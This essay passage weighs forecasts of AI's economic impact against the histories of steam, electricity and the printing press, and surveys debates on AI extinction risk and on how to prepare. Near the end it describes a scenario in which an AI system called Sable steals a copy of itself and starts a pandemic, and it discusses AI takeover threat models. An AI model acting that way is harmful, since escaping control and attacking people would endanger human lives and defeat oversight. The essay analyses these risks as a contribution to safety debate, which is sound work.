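| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Even at its peak rate, steam would have raised output per worker by only about 8 per cent over twenty years. Its contribution was close to zero during the period usually called the industrial revolution. As late as 1830, water wheels supplied as much power as steam engines.

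Much of this delay came from the engine itself. A pre-Watt engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that an early twentieth-century engine could do with 2. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam power cost about the same in 1830 as in 1800, and became much cheaper only once engineers could build reliable high-pressure boilers. AI has improved far faster than steam engines did, so forecasters should not expect slow technical progress to delay it as it delayed steam. The delay that came from reorganising work may be a better guide.

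Crafts's method leaves out indirect benefits, such as cheap transport that let companies specialise, though he thinks these also came mostly after 1850. It also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in something else.

Crafts found that computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did, though economists at the time were puzzled that computers seemed to have no effect. A little under 0.2 points of the gap between computing and steam arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but computing's contribution is larger even without the adjustment. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

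Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and computing was apparently faster still. Three cases with flexible dates are weak grounds for extending the trend and predicting a delay of ten or twenty years for AI. In 2004, for example, Crafts put steam's peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention, which is equally fair because the peak lasted from 1850 to 1870.

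### Costs that come before benefits

Official statistics can also make a new technology look less useful than it is. Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off production to redesign the company's work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though the ten are creating something valuable. Two years later, the same 100 employees produce 115 units. Measured productivity has now risen by 28 per cent from its low, although part of that rise is the return on the earlier investment.

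Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after its shape on a graph, a dip followed by a rise. They estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would make American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. In a 2018 version, they put the gap at the end of 2004 at 11.3 per cent. Official statistics therefore understated growth between those dates by about 0.3 per cent a year, which is a substantial error but far too small to have concealed a transformation of the economy.

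The J-curve can become an excuse, because it lets people explain a fall in productivity as investment in AI and a rise as evidence that AI is working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this by using stock prices to estimate how much companies have really invested, but stock prices can be badly wrong during a boom. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These self-reported figures are consistent with either a J-curve or agents that are not very useful.

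### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general forecast on this history in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be about as important as electricity and to take decades to have its full effect. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same name.

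| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn what the tool is good for |
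| Diffusion through society | Extreme personalisation | Companies, professions and laws have to change, often all at once |

Self-driving cars illustrate the second stage. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing chess against itself to become better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only gradually, since a mistake can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the last stage is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

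They also argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how much people use it and what for. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, it had raised labour productivity by between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent.

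Steam at its peak took between four months and a little over two years to produce gains of that size. If the estimate is right, generative AI was already adding to growth about as fast as steam ever did within two years of ChatGPT's release. The estimate's range is wide, and time saved does not always become extra output. Still, the comparison suggests that AI will change the economy faster than steam did, even on the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor chose.

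In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" did not mean predictable or unimportant, and that their thesis was about how technology affects society, not about any particular effect. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so they said that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test.

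Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower predictions are easier to check. They expect AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction now looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is close to the test Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, though it isn't a perfect match, since people who give to charity may well want to.

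### A century in a decade

People who expect much faster change often use a different historical exercise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the technological progress of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years. Chemists would have split uranium in 1926, the first atomic bomb would have exploded early in 1927, and astronauts would have landed on the Moon in 1929. If events had sped up as well, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. Leaders would have had about 31 hours instead of thirteen days to deal with the Cuban missile crisis, and they would have thought no faster than they did.

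MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this could happen. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do is growing more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few per cent. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research would therefore grow far faster than ever before. How much progress this would bring is less certain, since sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers.

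Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology and medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thought powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations, but he accepts that cells grow at their own pace, experiments take time, and laws protect patients. These limits are why he predicts that progress will be about ten times as fast, not a thousand times.

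He is optimistic because cleverness can sometimes shorten the slow steps. Clinical trials take years partly because many drugs have small effects that only a long study of many patients can detect. A drug that worked very well would need a shorter trial. In 2020, for example, companies tested and won authorisation for the first Covid vaccines in less than a year, although the emergency and heavy public funding also helped.

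### The premise they disagree about

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how much depends on the slow steps. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three to design and seven to test. If AI could design it instantly, the process would still take seven years, so it would be only 1.4 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate nine of the ten years, including most of the testing. This calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it slightly underestimates progress as a whole. If AI designed ten times as many good drugs, and there were enough patients and hospitals to test them all at the same time, patients would get ten times as many new treatments, though each would still take seven years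 to test.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members think the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and cautious institutions such as hospitals will matter much less. Doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to approve a system.

The two sides cite very different evidence on how much AI has already changed doctors' work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The questions were different, and "clinical decisions" could cover a lot of routine checking.

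The AI Futures Project also objects to the example of self-driving cars. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so twenty years can't be a fundamental limit, and an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person might not need so much practice. This is a good argument about learning but a weaker one about safety. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death, so showing that a car is safer than a person takes an enormous amount of driving, no matter how quickly the car learned.

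The AI Futures Project bases its main argument on AI companies, which face little regulation, understand their own models, and can start using a new one the day it is ready. If AI greatly sped up AI research at these companies, it might produce systems that could remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for instance by helping governments cut red tape. Slow adoption in hospitals would then delay change only temporarily.

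Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most obstacles to building and using powerful AI are outside the AI system, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that things would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

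Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether a company could develop the necessary AI abilities mainly inside its own data centres. They think AI can acquire these abilities only through use in the real world, which takes time, so slow adoption will also slow invention. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will first automate AI research, which needs much less contact with the outside world, and that the resulting systems will learn the rest quickly. The forecasts of a compressed century rely on much the same premise, since they assume that AI can do the research and speed up many of the steps that follow it.

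The history of electricity gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because engineers discovered the best uses of electric motors partly by watching real factories. But it can't settle the question, because AI might be able to redesign the workplaces that use it, which electric motors couldn't do.

### A horsepower explosion?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have another objection to the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they said the term was like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower increased enormously, but so did trade, investment, scientific knowledge and the size of companies, and growth depended on all of them.

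By Crafts's figures, steam power in Britain rose from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 9.7 million in 1907, nearly 2,000 times as much. Yet income from steam engines in mines and factories never much exceeded 2 per cent of national income, and their direct contribution to growth stayed below 0.15 percentage points a year. Economists would expect this of an input that becomes abundant while others remain scarce. Once a mill has enough power, more horsepower is worth very little without more cotton, workers and customers.

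The comparison is weakest in that intelligence, unlike horsepower, helps to produce most of the economy's other inputs, including scientific knowledge and good management. A steam engine could drain a coal mine and so help to fuel other steam engines, but it could not invent a better boiler or persuade a bank to finance a railway. Intelligence may still not be enough to make the economy change faster, because people learn many things by trying them out.

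Erdil and Besiroglu expect economic growth to speed up dramatically once AI and robots can do most work. They think this will take a broad expansion of computers, data, factories and experience throughout the economy, not a sudden breakthrough in one laboratory.

### What the newest figures show

Both sides expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, so most adoption figures can't show which is right. The figures are more useful for testing the comparison with steam and electricity.

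The best figures on companies' use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in the results. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. But this comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because the Bureau counts a firm as a user even if only one employee occasionally asks a chatbot a question.

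Narayanan and Kapoor thought ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after the first 100 million users, because the total OpenAI reported had apparently only doubled a year later. By October 2025, however, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users. That growth shows how quickly a company can deploy AI, but it is weak evidence of how deeply people rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better example of slow use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that figure was for people with free accounts. He said it rose to 7 per cent within days once GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. So at least part of this barrier was a badly designed menu, which one software update could fix, but laws and professional habits will be harder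 to change.

Revenue is better evidence than user numbers that people find AI valuable, although the available figures come from the companies or from unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 (Sherwood News, 2026). Axios put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion in September 2026, and a source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is a little over 0.1 per cent of world output. Steam engines' share of British income was about the same between 1760 and 1800, and didn't reach 2.2 per cent until after 1870. If the companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass 2.2 per cent of world output in about three years, though very few businesses of this size keep growing so fast.

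Research on software shows the sort of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. By Amdahl's law, this is roughly what would happen if writing code had been a little over a third of the work of releasing a program and AI had sped up only that part. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that demand for new software is a further limit.

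The figures most relevant to the dispute are about AI research, and nearly all of them come from the AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but Help Net Security reports that more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help.

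Evidence from outside the AI companies is much thinner and less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the companies may have better internal systems. Still, the study suggests that AI can do much of the work of research but doesn't yet have the judgment to do it alone. If so, by Amdahl's law, the remaining human work would limit how fast research could go.

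If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, AI systems should be improving faster than before, but so far the pace looks steady. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 16 points a year. Research may have become harder, with only AI's help keeping progress from slowing. But a clear acceleration in this index, without a matching jump in spending on computers, would be much stronger evidence for *AI 2027* than any figure for how much code AI writes.

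## How should people prepare for effects they cannot foresee?

Someone who can't foresee what AGI will do to society still has to decide whether people should build it and how to prepare. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this ignorance is a reason to worry less about forecasts of disaster and go ahead with building it. He argued this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, using the printing press as his main example.

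### The argument from the printing press

Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. Cowen suggests that it also contributed to Europe's wars of religion and, centuries later, spread the ideas of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of all this, yet Cowen thinks anyone who could rerun history would keep the press. His argument has roughly six steps:

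1. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radically new technology.
2. AI is a radically new technology.
3. Nobody can therefore foresee AI's long-run effects, so every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.
4. The stability that most living Americans are used to is ending anyway, so giving up AI would not preserve it.
5. AI could bring immense benefits, and if America waits, China may build it first.
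6. Development should therefore go ahead.

Cowen also thinks people who keep arguing about AI talk themselves into expecting disaster, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a society would adapt. He does support research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied within three days, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

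Alexander suggested a better argument that Cowen might have intended, which is that extinction is unlikely because none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. He answered that more intelligent species had replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, which gives a base rate near 100 per cent. His count is too neat, since some of those species coexisted for a very long time. But the record of inventions is also biased, because nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone.

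Even if extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, its chance isn't necessarily about 1 per cent, because the number of outcomes depends on how finely someone divides them. If an alien starship were approaching, a person could make it seem safer just by listing fifty different gifts that the aliens might be bringing.

Alexander makes a similar mistake when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. A person who has no idea whether a hidden ball is red, blue or green can't give each colour 50 per cent. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular number. Alexander's own estimate, a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, rests on his views about AI, and Cowen would also need reasons specific to AI to call extinction unlikely.

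One such reason would be that AI, like a printing press, does nothing unless somebody uses it. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) separates things that are dangerous when left alone, such as hippos and smallpox, from things that are dangerous only when people use them badly, such as knives. The post groups AI with knives because computers had never shown any sign of resisting their users. This was a fair description of most software in March 2023, but companies now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

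### Is staying on the ground an option?

Cowen's original post contains his best answer to Alexander. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and replies that nobody can stay on the ground. The world is becoming less stable with or without AI, and AI might help people deal with other dangers, so the choice is between two uncertain futures.

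This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof that AI is safe before allowing it, because doing without AI has risks too. But it doesn't make extinction any less likely. To compare two uncertain futures, people need at least a rough idea of how likely each is to go badly, and Cowen says only that extinction is a "distant possibility".

People also have more than two choices. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner compares the debate to the early days of Covid, when some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted no restrictions. The better policy was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and use milder precautions in the meantime. He recommends pursuing alignment research with similar urgency, which is compatible with Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway.

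About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people alive today, so by this rough calculation the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That is a tiny reduction, but a delay might not achieve even that. It could be useless if researchers learn nothing in the extra year, or harmful if a more reckless developer takes the lead.

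Cowen's third step therefore fails, and his fourth and fifth remain contested because they depend on what rivals would do and whether governments could cooperate. He thought international cooperation was unrealistic. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) discusses his early April response to a paper arguing that natural selection favours AI over humans, a post whose title ended "Model this!" Asking pessimists to state their assumptions precisely is reasonable, but Cowen had just written that nobody can foresee such futures, so it is hard to see how any model could persuade him.

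### Could anyone have steered the industrial revolution?

Even a correct warning is useless if nobody can act on it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) questions the common argument that people should work on AI because it will change the world so much. Steam power and electricity changed the world too, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on to make their effects foreseeably better today. An Englishman in 1780 who knew that industry was about to transform the world might have had no useful way to steer it.

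Garfinkel says that what matters is leverage over the long-run future. To have it, a person must find an issue whose outcome is still undecided and will last, and must be able to tell in advance which outcome is better. He finds few historical examples, mainly choices about major religions, which have lasted for thousands of years. It is also hard to know what people in a very different world would want earlier generations to have fixed in place.

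The Englishman still had some power to act. In 1787 a small group in London began campaigning against the slave trade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. The campaigners didn't need to foresee the industrial revolution, because the slave trade was already plainly wrong. The ban has lasted, but it did not make industrialisation humane, since Britain's mills went on using cotton grown by slaves for decades.

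People may have more influence over AI than they had over steam power, because a few companies decide how to train the most advanced AI systems, whereas nobody decided that Britain should industrialise. Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. He thought it could plausibly do lasting good, and estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were then working on it with the very long term in mind.

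### Szilard's secrecy campaign

The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, is a good test of Garfinkel's argument because he foresaw a dangerous technology years in advance and tried to do something about it. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They considered his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected that he had taken out a patent to make money. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

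When Szilard learned in January 1939 that chemists had split uranium, nobody knew whether each split atom released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

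By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard's experiments suggested that each split atom released about two neutrons, and Germany had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his allies got Fermi to delay publication and won promises of support from physicists in Washington and Britain, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team worried about losing credit and funding. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, which they thought only two refugees were promoting. A misleading press release had also convinced them that the secret was already out.

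In April the French published their estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries. Weart writes that the campaign came close to success and then "failed disastrously".

Szilard tried again in 1940 and had more success. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay one that suggested how to make a plutonium bomb. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. At Szilard's urging, a senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to keep the result secret. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers before publication, and within weeks American physicists were censoring all their research on fission without any government order.

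Weart thinks this may have affected the war, because German physicists later mismeasured carbon and spent years trying to get enough heavy water to use instead. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives reasons to doubt this. Soviet physicists published the correct properties of graphite, a form of carbon, in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. German physicists also independently worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner. The secrecy even alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that America was working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

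Grace, who also wrote the study of discontinuities, studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her study. She concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt also achieved less than people often assume. It led to a government committee, but Grace finds no sign that the committee caused the American programme to speed up later.

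Szilard's campaign is therefore a partial answer to Garfinkel. Early warning led to useful action because only a few laboratories could make the key measurements and journal editors could delay publication. But it affected only a few years of research and did not change the long-run future of nuclear weapons. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report arguing that Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence the government's decisions about the bomb, including how to use it. The report concludes that only decision-makers can reliably affect such decisions. Langosco accepts a weaker conclusion, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with.

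### Easy calls and hard calls

Cowen assumes that people who can't predict the details of the future can't predict its outcome either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, disagree in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube dropped into hot water will end up, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, it is hard to predict a lottery's winning numbers but easy to predict that a particular ticket will lose.

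Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict when superintelligence (AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task) will arrive, or what method it would use against humanity. But they think it is easy to predict that superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that everyone will die if anyone builds it with anything like current techniques.

The distinction is sound, and it shows why Cowen's first step doesn't rule out every long-run forecast. But melting ice is easy to predict because people understand heat and have watched ice melt many times, so they know that nearly every path leads to the same end. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the claim that nearly every path leads to extinction depends on a theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would choose to, and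 thinks the comparison with physics implies too much confidence.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) says the prediction that AI will cause extinction depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, and what people will do before it exists. If extinction requires the pessimistic answer to all three, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the others, the chance of extinction is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each answer would need a probability of more than 98 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would have many ways to win and needs only one. That makes a misaligned system more likely to win, but it doesn't make alignment more likely to be hard.

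Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but that the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Kraus's main objection is that this assumes a sharp break between the two kinds of system. If AI improves gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Even gradual progress would eventually reach a system whose failure would be fatal, but the smaller the steps, the more that system would resemble the last one developers could safely test. Transformer's *Book Review* similarly complains of too many assumptions without enough justification.

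Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case when they say that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Quirk thinks this is enough to justify not building superintelligence, whether the chance of disaster is 10 or 90 per cent.

### What people can do in the meantime

The main ways to prepare address different kinds of ignorance, and some would have much greater downsides than others if AI develops slowly.

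| Response | What people don't know | Cost if AI proves slow |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast what AGI would look like, not when it will come | What kind of system will arrive, what it will need and who will control it | Researchers' time, some of it spent on the wrong kind of system |
| Write scenarios | How several changes will affect one another | Little money, but some public trust if people took the scenarios as predictions |
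| Agree on early indicators | How soon a change is coming | Years of testing and some false alarms |
| Prefer reversible decisions | Whether a use of AI will do more good than harm | Benefits that arrive late |
| Build institutions early | Which emergency will come, and whether there will be time to organise once it does | Salaries, and rules that may fit outdated technology and hinder useful work |

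Ord's report includes a useful model for forecasting what AGI would look like. He drew a diagram of everything an atomic bomb required, showing which parts were necessary and which were alternatives. For example, a country needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, and a plutonium bomb required a reactor. In early 1940 nobody could have completed the diagram, but even a partial one would have shown that uranium and reactors were worth watching, regardless of when the first bomb would be built. People may still picture the wrong technology. Garfinkel notes that much early writing on AI accidents imagined a system that becomes highly capable before it receives a goal. In modern machine learning, developers usually choose the goal or feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it trains.

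A scenario can show where people might intervene, even if it never comes true. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which an AI system called Sable steals a copy of itself and uses biology laboratories to start a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes, for instance by improving security at AI companies and laboratories. He also criticises the story because the rest of the world hardly reacts, and nobody suspects an AI system even after years of plague. A scenario writer who leaves out such reactions will miss many ways people could prevent the disaster.

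Indicators work best when people agree beforehand what each result would mean. In 1939 physicists had an excellent indicator, the number of neutrons that each split atom released. They knew roughly what number would make a chain reaction possible, but they still took more than a year to agree on secrecy. AI has no comparable number. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review of the book describes the hope that people can take modest steps now and decide what to do when the danger is clearer. MIRI doubts that a clear enough warning will come in time. Indicators take little enough effort to be worth having even if MIRI is right, but relying on them alone would be unwise.

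Szilard and Breit's schemes were reversible. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date and print them later, so authors would keep the credit for their discoveries. If the danger had turned out to be imaginary, the journals could have printed the papers, whereas Joliot could not take back what he had published. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to let anyone download a model, because they can withdraw an online service but can't recall downloaded copies. Caution can also have irreversible effects if a rival gains a permanent lead in the meantime, as Cowen worries China might.

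MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagined a century of progress in a decade, worry about AI takeover, new weapons, concentrated power and bad values becoming permanent. If such problems arrive within a few years of each other, governments may not have time to create institutions to deal with them. Szilard's two attempts at secrecy give some support to building institutions early. In 1939 he had to put together an international agreement by telegram in a few weeks, and it collapsed when one laboratory refused. In 1940 Breit worked through the National Research Council, which already existed and which journal editors respected, and had almost complete cooperation within weeks. The war also helped, since France was falling and few physicists still objected to secrecy.

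An early institution is the most expensive of these preparations if AI develops slowly, and Garfinkel's doubt about what to fix in place applies to its rules. But the Council was useful in 1940 even though its founders knew nothing about fission when they set it up in 1916. Governments could similarly hire people who understand AI and give them the power to inspect AI companies, without yet writing detailed rules for systems that nobody has built.
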